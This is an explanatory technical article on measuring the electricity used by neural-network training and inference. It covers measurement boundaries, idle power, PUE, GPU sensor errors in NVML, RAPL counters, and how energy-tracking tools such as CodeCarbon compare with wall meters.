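# Measuring the energy consumption of neural-network training and inference, and the case for standardised evaluation pipelines

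## What an energy measurement counts

A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. Setting those weights takes electricity, and so does every later use of the network. Researchers measure this electricity to compare models and find waste in them, and planners need the figures to forecast demand for power. The figures that researchers and companies report for one chatbot answer vary roughly a hundredfold, according to *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), an open database of 134 estimates. Most of this spread arises because they include different parts of the system and assign the energy to different units of work.

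The work measured is either training or inference. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) describes training as a loop in which the machine feeds examples through the network, scores the predictions and adjusts the weights. Inference uses the trained network to answer a query. A training run ends, so its energy is a single total. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and researchers usually report its energy per answer or per image.

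Training and inference both consist of a huge number of simple arithmetic operations. They run on an accelerator, a chip that performs many such operations at once. The accelerator is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's equivalent, the TPU. The rest of the server, called the host, is made up of the main processor (CPU), memory, storage, fans and power supply.

### Power and energy

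Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, in watts (W). Energy is power added up over time. One joule (J) is one watt for one second, one watt-hour (Wh) is one watt for one hour, or 3,600 J, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. If P(t) is the power at time t, the energy of a job is the integral of P from the job's start to its end:

E = ∫ P(t) dt

Most instruments deliver separate readings and no continuous curve, so in practice the integral becomes a sum. Each reading P is multiplied by the interval Δt until the next one:

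E ≈ P₁Δt₁ + P₂Δt₂ + … + PₙΔtₙ

If three power readings taken ten seconds apart are 200, 300 and 250 W, and each is assumed to hold for the following ten seconds, the total energy is 7,500 J, or about 2.1 Wh.

The sum assumes that power stays constant between readings, but it often changes. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of language models, samples GPU power every half second, as a compromise between noise and the burden of logging. Longer intervals risk larger errors. Jagannadharao, Beckage and colleagues (2024), in *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation*, describe experiments at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory whose instruments recorded power once a minute, so a one-second spike could be counted as a full minute of high draw. The experimenters repeated the same calculations many times, in jobs of half an hour to sixteen hours, so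 that the timing errors averaged out. Some chips also keep a running total of energy, so the energy used is the difference between two readings. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how language models generate several candidate answers, reads the GPU's total before and after each query.

A program can draw less power than another and still use more energy, because it runs for longer. A program that draws 300 W for one hour uses 300 Wh, while one that draws 200 W for two hours uses 400 Wh.

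### Three ways to get a number

A static estimate multiplies the running time by a fixed power rating, without any measurement of the actual power draw. The rating is typically the thermal design power (TDP), the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove when the hardware works at its limit. The method needs only the type of hardware and the hours of use, so it still works years after a training run, when nobody can recover the real power draw. However, hardware seldom runs at its rating. Newkirk's group examined servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and a rating of 10.2 kW, and found that even heavy training drew no more than 76% of that on average. For a ten-hour run, the rating gives 102 kWh, but the server would have used at most 78 kWh. Across the group's test workloads, estimates from the rating were off by 27 to 37%.

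A power counter is a reading that the chip supplies to software, through NVML on NVIDIA hardware and RAPL on Intel hardware. Counters require no extra equipment, and a program can record them alongside its own progress, which makes it easy to match energy to a piece of work. However, they cover only certain components, and many of the values are approximate. They are also often unavailable to people who rent their computers. *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (Pathania, Bamby and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 tools and found that most software of this type does not work on most cloud machines, because users cannot access the registers that hold the readings.

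An external meter usually sits between the computer and the wall socket. It measures the energy used by every component, including losses in the power supply. *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning* (Rodriguez, Degioanni and colleagues, 2024), a review of 118 studies, treats this approach as the baseline for judging the others. External meters need calibration and are costly to install across a large fleet. They also give only one total for the whole machine, so they can't show how much electricity each program used when two are running.

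Many published figures combine these approaches. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, for instance, adds GPU energy read from a counter to CPU energy estimated by a tool. A figure described as "measured" may therefore be partly an estimate.

### The measurement boundary

Any energy measurement, whatever the instrument, needs a measurement boundary, which is the list of parts whose electricity counts towards the total. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) say that published estimates for similar tasks differ by a factor of ten because there is no agreed boundary. They build their own boundary in layers, starting from the chip.

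The innermost layer of an energy measurement is the accelerators that run the job. The second is the host, which draws power whenever the accelerators work because they cannot run without it. The third is idle capacity, the machines an operator keeps on to absorb a surge in traffic or the failure of other machines. The outermost layer is facility overhead, which includes cooling, power conversion and the building's other loads. Elsworth's group leaves out the external network, the user's phone or laptop, and the training of the model. Bahi's database records a fifth component, the energy used to manufacture the hardware, which is a different kind of quantity from the electricity a job uses while it runs.

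In practice, cooling falls into more than one layer. The NVIDIA servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied contain twelve fan modules on the server's side of the meter. Any energy figure for the server therefore includes some cooling, while cooling equipment outside the server counts as facility overhead.

The boundary of a measurement also includes when it starts and stops. A model has to be loaded into memory before it can answer anything, and the first few runs are often untypical. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* excludes loading and warm-up, includes the final vote among candidate answers, covers only the GPU and does not subtract idle energy. These choices are debatable, but the paper states them, so a reader can tell what would have to change before its figure could be compared with another.

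### Idle power

A computer that is switched on draws electricity even when it is doing no work. This idle power can be large. Jagannadharao and colleagues list idle draws of 220 to 403 W for the servers at the renewable-energy laboratory. Four of the server types had the same pair of processors and no GPU, but their idle draws ranged from 220 to 388 W, depending on how much memory and storage they held.

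An absolute energy figure includes everything the machine used while the job ran. A marginal figure subtracts the energy the machine would have used while idle. The marginal figure suits someone whose machine would have been on anyway and who wants to know what a change in the code would save, but it can mislead when comparing machines. Jagannadharao's group imagines a program that can use only two processor cores, run once on a two-core device and once on a slightly faster device with 36 cores. The larger device finishes sooner and has the lower marginal energy, but its total is higher because its 34 unused cores also draw power. The group recommends reporting both figures where possible.

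Subtracting idle power can also hide the waste an engineer is looking for. In the laboratory's neural-network experiments, processors used far more energy waiting for data than computing. A machine waiting for data draws only a little more power than an idle one, so a marginal figure would leave out most of that energy. The baseline is also uncertain, because servers of the same model draw slightly different amounts of power when idle.

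This idle draw, from the machine running the job, is separate from the idle capacity in Google's boundary, which consists of other machines held in reserve.

### Power usage effectiveness

Few people who run neural networks can meter the building's cooling plant, so they estimate the facility's overhead using power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility uses another 0.2 Wh for every watt-hour the servers use, so multiplying a server's energy by 1.2 includes this overhead. Any error in the server figure carries over into the result.

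The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced the power usage effectiveness (PUE) ratio in 2007. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, put the industry average at 1.52, while new, well-designed sites in favourable climates routinely reach 1.3 or lower. That average counts every site equally, regardless of size. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights sites by capacity and gives an average of 1.36. A researcher who does not know where a job ran has to assume a value, and using 1.52 instead of 1.36 raises the resulting energy estimate by about 12%.

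PUE also gives only a rough estimate of a single job's overhead, because an annual ratio assigns each job an average share of cooling power. Actual cooling power lags behind changes in the computing load, is not proportional to it, and varies with the weather. Donnellan's group considers PUE best suited to tracking one site over time or spotting trends in large samples, and less suited to comparing a few different facilities.

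### The functional unit

An amount of energy means little until it is attached to an amount of work. The functional unit, a term from life-cycle assessment, is the piece of work to which the energy is assigned: one training run, one classified image, one answer, or one token. A token is the fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads and writes. (Elsworth and colleagues use the phrase differently, for the serving computer whose electricity they count.)

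The choice of unit can determine which network appears to use less energy. Researchers at Intel Labs found that one epoch, a single pass through the training data, took less energy for a transformer than for an LSTM, an older type of neural network. They could not conclude that transformers took less energy to train overall, because the two types need different numbers of epochs to learn the same task.

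The same unit may also measure different things. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, defines energy per token as energy divided by the number of tokens. For fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, it counts the training tokens. For inference, it counts only the tokens that the model generates, although the energy includes reading the prompt. A long question with a short answer therefore has a high energy per token, for reasons unrelated to the model's efficiency. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) compares tokens from different set-ups only if they meet the same requirements for speed and quality, so that a model cannot appear more efficient by being slow or writing badly.

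### One job, four figures

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measurement boundary alone can change a result. A job runs for two hours on a server with one GPU. The GPU averages 300 W and the host 150 W. The server draws 120 W when idle, and the data centre has a PUE of 1.2.

| Boundary | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 300 W × 2 h | 600 Wh |
| Whole server | (300 W + 150 W) × 2 h | 900 Wh |
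| Server less idle power | (450 W − 120 W) × 2 h | 660 Wh |
| Server with facility overhead | 900 Wh × 1.2 | 1,080 Wh |

All four figures are correct. The largest is 1.8 times the smallest, with the same job, the same machine and perfect instruments.

Comparing figures from different rows can mislead. Suppose a second team runs a rival model on the same task and reports 700 Wh, counting only the GPU. The rival seems to need about a third less energy than the first team's 1,080 Wh, but it needs a sixth more than the 600 Wh figure, which also counts only the GPU. A reader can't always correct the mismatch afterwards. The PUE is enough to get from 900 to 1,080 Wh, but getting from 600 to 900 Wh takes a reading of the host, and if the first team never took one, the reader has to guess.

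### Accuracy, repeatability and reproduction

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to a true value of the measurand, the quantity intended to be measured. Repeatability is the closeness of repeated measurements to one another when they are taken over a short period with the same procedure, operators, instrument, conditions and place. An instrument can have one without the other. For example, a power counter that always reads 10% low will return nearly the same wrong figure every time.

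The vocabulary defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the measurand. No instrument can reduce it. For the invented job, "the energy of the job" is so loose a definition that at least four true values satisfy it. "The energy of the whole server during the two hours, idle power included" has much less definitional uncertainty.

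A team that repeats a run on the same machine learns how repeatable its result is, but not whether anyone else would get it. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from ACM, the computing society that certifies research papers, defines two ways a different team can confirm a result. The result is reproduced if that team uses the same experimental set-up, including the original code, and replicated if it uses a set-up developed independently. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so they may have the opposite meanings in older computing papers.

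Energy measurements are hard to reproduce even in this narrower sense. A neural network's score on a fixed set of test images depends almost entirely on the weights and the images, so another laboratory can download both, run them on a different computer and expect very nearly the same score. The energy use will differ, because the second computer has different chips, idle draw and power supply. Software that handles requests one at a time (a batch size of one) can also leave much of an accelerator unused and raise the energy used per answer. Jagannadharao and colleagues list room temperature, background programs, power-management settings and hardware wear as further factors. At Intel Labs, much of the variation between epochs came from the complexity of the examples in each batch.

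Elsworth's group reports that two measurement approaches gave very different results for the same published model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. One found about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other about 0.3 Wh. Energy use depends on the software, the machine and the conditions as well as the model, so the model's name alone is not enough to determine it.

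## The power sensor inside the GPU

Researchers measuring a GPU's energy use usually start with a power sensor on the card itself. On NVIDIA cards, programs read this sensor through NVML, the company's monitoring library, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML. Both come with the driver, and neither needs administrator rights. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, looked at seven earlier studies that relied on these readings. Five gave no details of their method, and the other two assumed that the sensor samples evenly over time. Any error margin they quoted was the ±5 W in NVIDIA's documentation.

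The group then tested the sensor on more than 70 GPUs, covering over 25 models and all 12 generations with power management. The sample included data-centre, workstation and gaming cards. Ten were A100s and ten were H100s, the data-centre cards then most common in AI work.

### How the card measures its power

Electric power is voltage multiplied by current. A chip can measure voltage directly but has to infer current. On its way to the GPU, the electricity therefore passes through a shunt resistor, a component with a very small, known resistance. By Ohm's law, the current is the voltage across the resistor divided by its resistance:

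I = V(shunt) ÷ R

P = V(supply) × I

Yang and colleagues took apart a GeForce RTX 2060 Super, a gaming card, and found 5-milliohm shunt resistors. A voltage of 50 millivolts across one of these means a current of 10 A, or 120 W from a 12 V supply. A current-monitoring chip on the back of the board takes the measurement. The oldest cards and some cheap ones lack these parts and instead estimate power from the activity of the GPU's circuits.

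The method has an unavoidable error because no resistor has exactly its nominal resistance. If the true resistance is 5% below nominal, every power reading is 5% too low.

### The reference meter and the test load

To check the sensor, the group measured the card's power independently with the ElmorLabs PMD, a commercial device that sits between the computer's power supply and the card and has its own shunt resistors. A card also draws up to 75 W through its motherboard slot, so they placed an adapter in the slot to route that power through the meter too. The software supplied with the device updates only ten times a second, so the group wrote a replacement that recorded 5,000 samples a second.

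They also needed a load whose power they knew in advance. Their test program switches the GPU between low and high power in a square wave. It sleeps during the low state and runs a long chain of multiplications and additions during the high state. Each step needs the previous result, so the length of the chain determines how long the high state lasts. The number of processor blocks in use sets the height of the wave. An ordinary neural network would have been a poorer test because its power changes in ways the experimenter does not control.

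### The error in watts

The group first held the load steady at seven levels, from idle to full power, and compared nvidia-smi with the meter. On an RTX 3090, plotting one set of readings against the other gave an almost perfectly straight line, but its slope was not 1, so the error was a percentage of the reading rather than a fixed number of watts. Across the cards the group could test with the meter, the error was mostly within ±5%. For a card drawing 700 W, a 5% error is 35 W, seven times the documented margin.

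The reference meter can also be wrong by almost 3% for a card that draws 300 W at 12 V, since it is rated at ±0.1 V and ±0.5 A. Part of the 5% may therefore come from the meter.

A proportional error matters little when an engineer compares two programs on one card, since both readings are off by the same factor. It matters more when comparing different cards, because the group found no pattern in the error by model or manufacturer. One card may read 5% low and an identical one 5% high, so the same job would seem to use about 10% more energy on the second card. Averaging over many cards may reduce the error, but this isn't guaranteed.

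### The error in time

The timing of the readings causes larger errors. A program can query nvidia-smi at any frequency, but the value changes only at fixed intervals, about every 20 ms on the V100 and every 100 ms on the A100. Yang and colleagues wanted to know how much of each interval the value represents.

The period of the square wave matched the update interval. If each reading averaged the whole interval, it would always include one high and one low state, so the readings would stay flat at the midpoint. They stayed flat on the RTX 3090 but swung up and down on the A100, so each A100 reading had to cover only part of the interval.

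To find the length of that part, the group simulated the sensor. They took the metered power, averaged it over a trial window before each reading, and compared the resulting curve with the one from nvidia-smi. A search then found the window that gave the closest match. Using the known square wave in place of the metered power worked nearly as well, so they could run the test on cards in distant data centres where they had no meter. The results depend on the card, the driver and the query option:

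| GPU | Driver and query option | New reading every | Time averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations (2016–2018) | All | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing generation | All | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | All | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Other Ampere cards and the Ada generation, such as the RTX 3090 and 4090 | Default, except in driver 530 | 100 ms | 1 second |
| The same cards | Default in driver 530; "instant" in later drivers | 100 ms | 100 ms |
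| H100 | Default or "average" | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100 | "Instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |

On an A100, the sensor measures power during only 25% of the running time. One short program, run four times on this card, produced readings from 80 to 200 W. The paper's abstract also applies the 25% figure to the H100, but its detailed results limit this to the "instant" option. The H100's default is a one-second average. If the card computes that average from the same 25 ms samples, as the group's description of the two options suggests, the average also misses the power drawn between samples.

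Suppose, for example, that a load alternates between 100 W and 400 W every 50 ms, so that a full cycle takes 100 ms and the true mean is 250 W. The sensor also gives a reading every 100 ms, but each reading averages only 25 ms of that time. Because the two periods match, the 25 ms window falls at the same point in every cycle. All the readings are 100 W if the window falls in the low half, 400 W if it falls in the high half, and 280 W if it covers 10 ms of low power and 15 ms of high power. Over an hour, the load uses 250 Wh, but the recorded total could be anything from 100 to 400 Wh.

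The problem would not be visible in the record, because a constant 400 W looks like a steady load. Querying more often would only return the same values again. The user also cannot move the window, whose timing depends on when the machine started.

The load and the sensor rarely match perfectly. If the cycle takes 101 ms, the window shifts by 1 ms with each reading and passes through the whole cycle in about ten seconds, so the average approaches 250 W. The fault is therefore most serious for short measurements.

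If the sensor reports a one-second average, the reported power climbs for a full second after a load starts, and the first readings mostly reflect what the card was doing before. A program that runs for 200 ms may end before the reading has risen far.

### Correcting the readings

Yang and colleagues propose a procedure that works with the built-in sensor alone:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, so that errors at the start and end become a small part of the total.
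2. If the sensor covers only part of each interval, insert eight short delays, evenly spaced among the repetitions.
3. Repeat the whole measurement four times, with a random pause before each new trial.
4. Discard the repetitions that ran while the reported power was still rising, and shift the remaining readings back in time to line up with the work that produced them.

The delays shift the load relative to the sensor's window. In the example above, each 25 ms delay shifts it by a quarter of a cycle, so four successive readings are 100, 100, 400 and 400 W, and their mean is the correct 250 W. On a real A100 with a 100 ms load, the standard deviation of the error across trials was up to 30% without the delays and below 5% with them.

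The correction for delay depends on the card and the query option. On an RTX 3090 with 100 ms averages, the group discarded the first 250 ms of readings, the time the card takes to reach full power, and shifted the rest 100 ms earlier. With one-second averages, they discarded the first 1,250 ms.

They then measured nine real workloads, including image classification and language processing, in two ways. Running each program once and accepting nvidia-smi's figures gave an average error of 39.27%, compared with 4.89% for the full procedure. The paper reports this drop of about 34 percentage points as a 35% reduction, but the procedure removed almost nine-tenths of the error. The remaining 5% or so matched the error of each card's resistors, which repeating the measurement cannot remove. A laboratory with an external meter can measure that error once for each card and correct for it.

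The comparison somewhat overstates the procedure's benefit, because a single short run is the hardest case for the sensor. A training run of several hours already contains thousands of similar steps, so much of the timing error should average out without special treatment. Repeating such a run 32 times would also be impractical. The procedure is most useful for measuring a single operation or a single answer from a model.

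### Newer cards and drivers

NVIDIA has since extended the readings but explained little more about them. In its current manual, it defines the average reading as the mean power draw over the last second. This reading is available on Ampere and newer cards "except GA100", the chip in the A100. NVIDIA describes the instantaneous reading only as the last measured power draw. Neither entry gives an error margin or the share of time the sensor covers.

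The option names can also mislead. The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, and Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" GPU reading rose when only the CPU was working, because it covered the whole package. The "average" reading covered the GPU. The sensor also left wider gaps than on the A100, covering 20 ms of GPU activity and 10 ms of CPU activity in every 100 ms. The manual now lists separate module readings, which include the CPU, for Hopper and newer data-centre products.

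Some newer software returns more frequent power readings. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) used an H100 in a Grace Hopper system with a version 550 driver. On that setup, NVML supplies a history of power readings 20 ms apart. If each reading were an average over its full 20 ms, the readings would leave no time unmeasured, but the spacing alone doesn't prove that they are averaged this way.

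Many data-centre GPUs also have a counter that keeps a running total of energy. Three papers disagree about how far to trust it. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats the counter as exact because the hardware adds up the energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers it to power readings because one-second averages cannot separate the short phases of a language model's work. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) considers simple use of the counter unreliable on the A100 and H100 because the sensor samples only a quarter of the running time.

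The counter removes the error caused by how often a program requests a reading. But if the card calculates the total from the same 25 ms samples, the counter still misses the energy used between them. Yang's group tested the power readings, not the counter, so its 25% figure doesn't show whether the counter has this fault. A square-wave test of the counter against an external meter could show this.

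*Minibatch persistency* reports that the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own lack the counter. On a university's Blackwell server cards, a newer generation than the H100, nvidia-smi indicated that the counter was missing, but the researchers found it by querying NVML directly.

In that case, nvidia-smi and NVML gave different results on the same hardware. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*. They trained 500 image-recognition networks on an H100 and compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. They set their program to take ten readings a second. An epoch lasted 11.8 seconds on average, so it should have produced more than 100 readings, but 39% of epochs had ten or fewer, and the power recorded for these was falsely low.

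The correlation with the meter was 0.99 for whole training runs but only 0.64 for single epochs (1 would be perfect agreement). When the group left out epochs with too few readings, the single-epoch correlation rose to 0.95. It was 0.99 in a smaller follow-up with 20 networks that read NVML directly. The sensor was the same throughout, so the software that collected the readings caused most of the disagreement.

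A log of the time between readings would expose a fault like this. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports a longest gap of 0.18 seconds on the machine where nvidia-smi was polled ten times a second, and 1.04 seconds on the machine where it was polled once a second.

Little testing of the newest consumer cards has been published. In July 2026, DORSAL, a computing laboratory at Polytechnique Montréal, described the RTX 5090's energy reporting as "not particularly well studied" and planned to test NVML with short bursts of load. Readings from AMD's GPUs need similar care. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) explains that several on-chip sensors smooth their readings by default, so reported power rises late and stays high after the work has ended. The paper treats readings as close to the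 true steady power only in the middle of a run, once the rise is complete.

### RAPL, the counter in the processor

The host's main processor has its own instrument. Intel introduced the Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) in 2011 to monitor and control the energy use of its chips. Diamond and Stoico (2026), in *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?*, describe it as a set of counters that record accumulated energy in microjoules and update about once a millisecond. Each counter covers one domain:

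- The package domain covers the entire processor chip.
- The core domain covers only the processor's cores.
- The uncore domain usually covers a built-in graphics unit or nearby components.
- The DRAM domain covers the attached memory.

The package already includes the cores, so adding the two would count some energy twice. Not every processor offers all four domains.

Early versions of RAPL estimated energy from the processor's activity. Intel later switched to measuring it, and Kocher and colleagues give this as the main reason researchers generally consider RAPL accurate on servers. Two readings are enough to calculate a job's total energy, so developers need frequent readings only to find out which part of a program used the energy.

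Frequent readings add overhead, because the monitoring program runs on the processor that it monitors. To measure this overhead, Diamond and Stoico ran six scientific test programs 15 times each, with no monitoring tool and with each of seven tools, two of which they wrote themselves. All seven tools read RAPL 1,000 times a second. In the baseline runs, which used no tool, the researchers read the counters only once before and once after each run.

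The slowdown depended on both the tool and the program. CodeCarbon, a package that estimates the carbon emissions of software, slowed one highly parallel program by 46.75%, from a median of 265 seconds to 389. It slowed another program by only 5.38%. Perf, a simple tool that comes with Linux, added at most 4.26% to the running time, and the researchers' own two tools added less than 3% in every test. Energy use mostly rose with running time, by more than 40% in CodeCarbon's worst case.

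Little of this overhead comes from reading the counter. Diamond and Stoico examined PowerJoular, another of the tools, on an otherwise idle computer. PowerJoular spent about 41% of its processor time reading files, 23% opening them and only 0.06% in the function that fetches the energy value. One of the researchers' tools avoids much of this work by keeping its files open, holding the samples in memory and writing them in batches.

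These figures describe an extreme case. Diamond and Stoico used a single small Intel computer and had to modify CodeCarbon, PowerJoular and Scaphandre to reach 1,000 readings a second. CodeCarbon normally takes one reading every 15 seconds. The overhead may still matter at more moderate rates. Diamond and Stoico cite earlier work by Raffin and Trystram that found significant overhead from Scaphandre and CodeCarbon at ten readings a second.

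### What the counters miss

NVML and RAPL together do not cover a whole server. Kocher and colleagues subtracted the counters' readings from the metered power of their machine, which had four H100s. The remainder was 783 W when the machine was idle and 941 W during a stress test of the processors and memory. Because the unmeasured power grew with the load, a single idle measurement cannot account for it.

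This affects the group's check of nvidia-smi. To isolate the GPU's power, they subtracted the processor and memory readings and a fixed 811 W from the server's total. The GPU drew only 146 to 305 W, so an error of a few tens of watts in the fixed value would change the result considerably. They found that nvidia-smi read low by a median of 8.3 Wh on training runs that used 67 Wh, but some of that difference may come from the subtraction. The correlations are more robust because adding a constant to every run's power barely affects them.

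Some servers have sensors on the main board that report the power of the whole system. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents on Blackwell GPUs, combines their readings with those from NVML and RAPL. It subtracts the power of the GPU, processor and memory from the system total. The remainder covers the fans, storage, voltage conversion and power supply.

It is hard to estimate a machine's total energy use from GPU readings alone. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tried to do this with NVML readings for 12 language models, and the average error ranged from 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the model. Even a perfect GPU sensor would not solve this problem, because it would not measure the energy used by the machine's other components.

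### What faster sampling reveals

van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, describe an external meter that takes 20,000 samples a second, about 2,000 times the rate at which most recent NVIDIA cards update their readings. The parts cost less than €100, and the design is open for anyone to build. Instead of a shunt resistor, the meter uses a Hall sensor, which detects the magnetic field around a current. Separate modules measure the power cable and the two supplies in the card's slot.

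Individual samples at the full rate are noisy. With a steady load of about 6 W, they spanned a range of 6.4 W. Averaging them down to 1,000 samples a second reduced the range to 1.2 W. The full rate is therefore best for seeing when power changes, while averages are better for measuring its exact level.

The group ran a two-second test load on an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada. Power jumped to about 95 W, then climbed to around 120 W as the card raised its clock speed. The load ran as a series of blocks, and PowerSensor3 recorded a brief dip in power between them. NVML's instantaneous reading followed the overall trend but missed the dips. The group judged NVML's one-second average "completely inadequate" for measuring the energy of a single operation. After the work ended, the card took more than a second to return to idle power, so a measurement that stops when the program ends leaves out some of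 the energy the program caused the card to use.

Built-in sensors can have good time resolution. On an AMD W7700, the card's own readings closely matched those from PowerSensor3. This was a single card, and AMD documents its sensor poorly, so the result may not hold for the company's other models.

Faster sampling also makes tuning quicker. Engineers often tune a GPU program by testing thousands of versions, each of which may run for only a few milliseconds. With the built-in sensor, the tuning software has to repeat each version for a second or two to collect enough readings. Van der Vlugt and colleagues point out that this takes time and energy, and that a long run of repetitions may not behave like normal use. Using PowerSensor3, they tested 5,120 versions of a signal-processing program in 2,274 seconds, and estimated that the same test with the built-in sensor would have taken 7,394 seconds.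 The most energy-efficient version did 12.7% more work per joule than the fastest one, but ran 21.5% slower.

To install the meter, someone has to open the server and fit a modified adapter between the card and its slot. People who rent GPUs in a data centre can't do that, so they depend on the built-in sensor and the software that reads it.

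## Energy-tracking software tested against a wall meter

Researchers who report energy use often rely on a ready-made tool that reads NVML and RAPL and may also estimate the power of parts that have no counter. The best-known tools began as carbon calculators, which multiply the energy a job uses by the emissions per unit of local electricity. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, counted nearly two million downloads of one such tool, CodeCarbon, and over 1,000 citations of another, the ML Emissions Calculator. CarbonTracker works much like CodeCarbon. Researchers can check these tools' figures against a meter at the wall socket, which measures the electricity the machine actually used.

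### What the tools read, assume and leave out

The ML Emissions Calculator is a web form. The user enters the type of GPU and the hours of use, and the calculator returns a static estimate based on the GPU's power rating. It assumes a single GPU, so users have to multiply the result by the number of GPUs they used.

CarbonTracker and CodeCarbon are Python packages that run alongside the job and add up power readings. CarbonTracker can also monitor only the first epoch of a training run and predict the rest. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) compares the internals of seven tools, and CodeCarbon's *Methodology* describes the current version of that package. The table's entries for the other two tools date from 2023.

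| | ML Emissions Calculator | CarbonTracker | CodeCarbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Power rating × time | NVML | NVML, or AMD's equivalent |
| Processor | Not counted | RAPL; otherwise not counted | RAPL or a similar counter; otherwise an estimate |
| Memory | Not counted | RAPL; otherwise not counted | Usually an estimate from the amount installed |
| Fans, storage, power-supply losses | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
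| Facility overhead | Not counted | Energy × 1.55 | Only if the user enters a PUE |
| Default interval between readings | None | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |

At these intervals the monitoring itself costs little. Bouza Heguerte's group measured about 1% of extra energy for CodeCarbon and for CarbonTracker.

The estimates matter most when the tool cannot read RAPL, which is common. CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* explains that Linux reserves the counter for administrators, because a program that can read it can infer what other programs on the machine are doing. Without RAPL, CodeCarbon looks up the processor's power rating (TDP) and scales it by the load, a number from 0 to 1:

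P = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

For a 100 W processor at half load, this gives 21 W. In the mode that tries to isolate one program, CodeCarbon instead assumes that power is proportional to load, so a program that keeps half the cores busy counts as 50 W. CodeCarbon calls these formulas plausible defaults but gives no measurements to support them. On the processors its developers profiled, the fallback's estimates ranged from 60% below RAPL's readings to 190% above them.

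### Fischer's test

Fischer compared CodeCarbon and a static estimate against a wall meter on one workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4090. The meter was a basic type that costs less than €10 but usually has no data output, so a camera photographed the display at the start and end of each run, and a small program converted the pictures into numbers. An LED light and a piece of white cardboard kept the display readable overnight.

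The test covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, with between 2 million and 23 billion weights. Each classifier classified images for two minutes, and each language model answered prompts for 15 minutes. Fischer averaged three runs of each model, with CodeCarbon running throughout. The static estimate for GPU runs was the running time multiplied by 300 W, the rating that the ML Emissions Calculator lists for the card.

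CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models fairly well but always underestimated energy use, by 20 to 30%. The static estimate was up to 40% too high for small models and about 40% too low for large ones. The language model Magistral, with 24 billion weights, had the highest average power draw at 534 W, almost twice the assumed 300 W. For the smaller classifiers, the static estimate was often closer to the meter reading than CodeCarbon's estimate.

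The short runs leave some doubt about the classifier results. A machine that draws 300 W uses only 10 Wh in two minutes, so a display that moves in steps of 1 Wh could cause an error of nearly 10%. Fischer gives neither the step size nor the accuracy of the meter. However, repeated runs mostly agreed closely, and this problem affects the 15-minute runs less.

The 300 W figure is also doubtful. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 450 W, so part of the static error comes from the number in the calculator's list. Using 450 W would have reduced the error for the largest models but increased it for the small ones. For Magistral, the estimate would have been 16% too low instead of 44%. If the 300 W estimate was 40% too high for a model, that model must have drawn about 214 W, and an estimate based on 450 W would have been 110% too high.

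The static estimate was most accurate for mid-sized models, probably because its errors roughly cancel there. The low rating and the omission of the host lower the estimate, while the assumption that the GPU always runs at full power raises it.

Fischer also ran the classifiers on the processor alone. CodeCarbon's error per 1,000 images was then more than ten times larger for nearly all of them, and for EfficientNetV2S it rose from 12 J to 5,225 J. Fischer concludes that the tools are less accurate for processor-only runs. But the comparison uses absolute errors, and a processor takes much longer than a GPU to classify the same images, so a tool with the same percentage error on both would also have a much larger error in joules on the processor.

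### Seven tools on three machines

One workstation cannot show whether a bias of 20 to 30% holds elsewhere. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues had already tested on three machines with meters: a cluster server with eight GPUs, a laboratory server with three and a personal computer with one. They trained two networks, a small one that recognises handwritten digits, which took about a minute, and one that removes noise from photographs, which took one to two hours. For four of the tools, they give the energy reported as a percentage of the meter's value:

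| Task and machine | CodeCarbon | CarbonTracker | Eco2AI | Experiment-Impact-Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, eight-GPU server | 96% | 66% | 55% | 13% |
| Digits, three-GPU server | 102% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| Digits, personal computer | 85% | 65% | 52% | – |
| Photographs, eight-GPU server | 80% | 64% | 60% | 63% |
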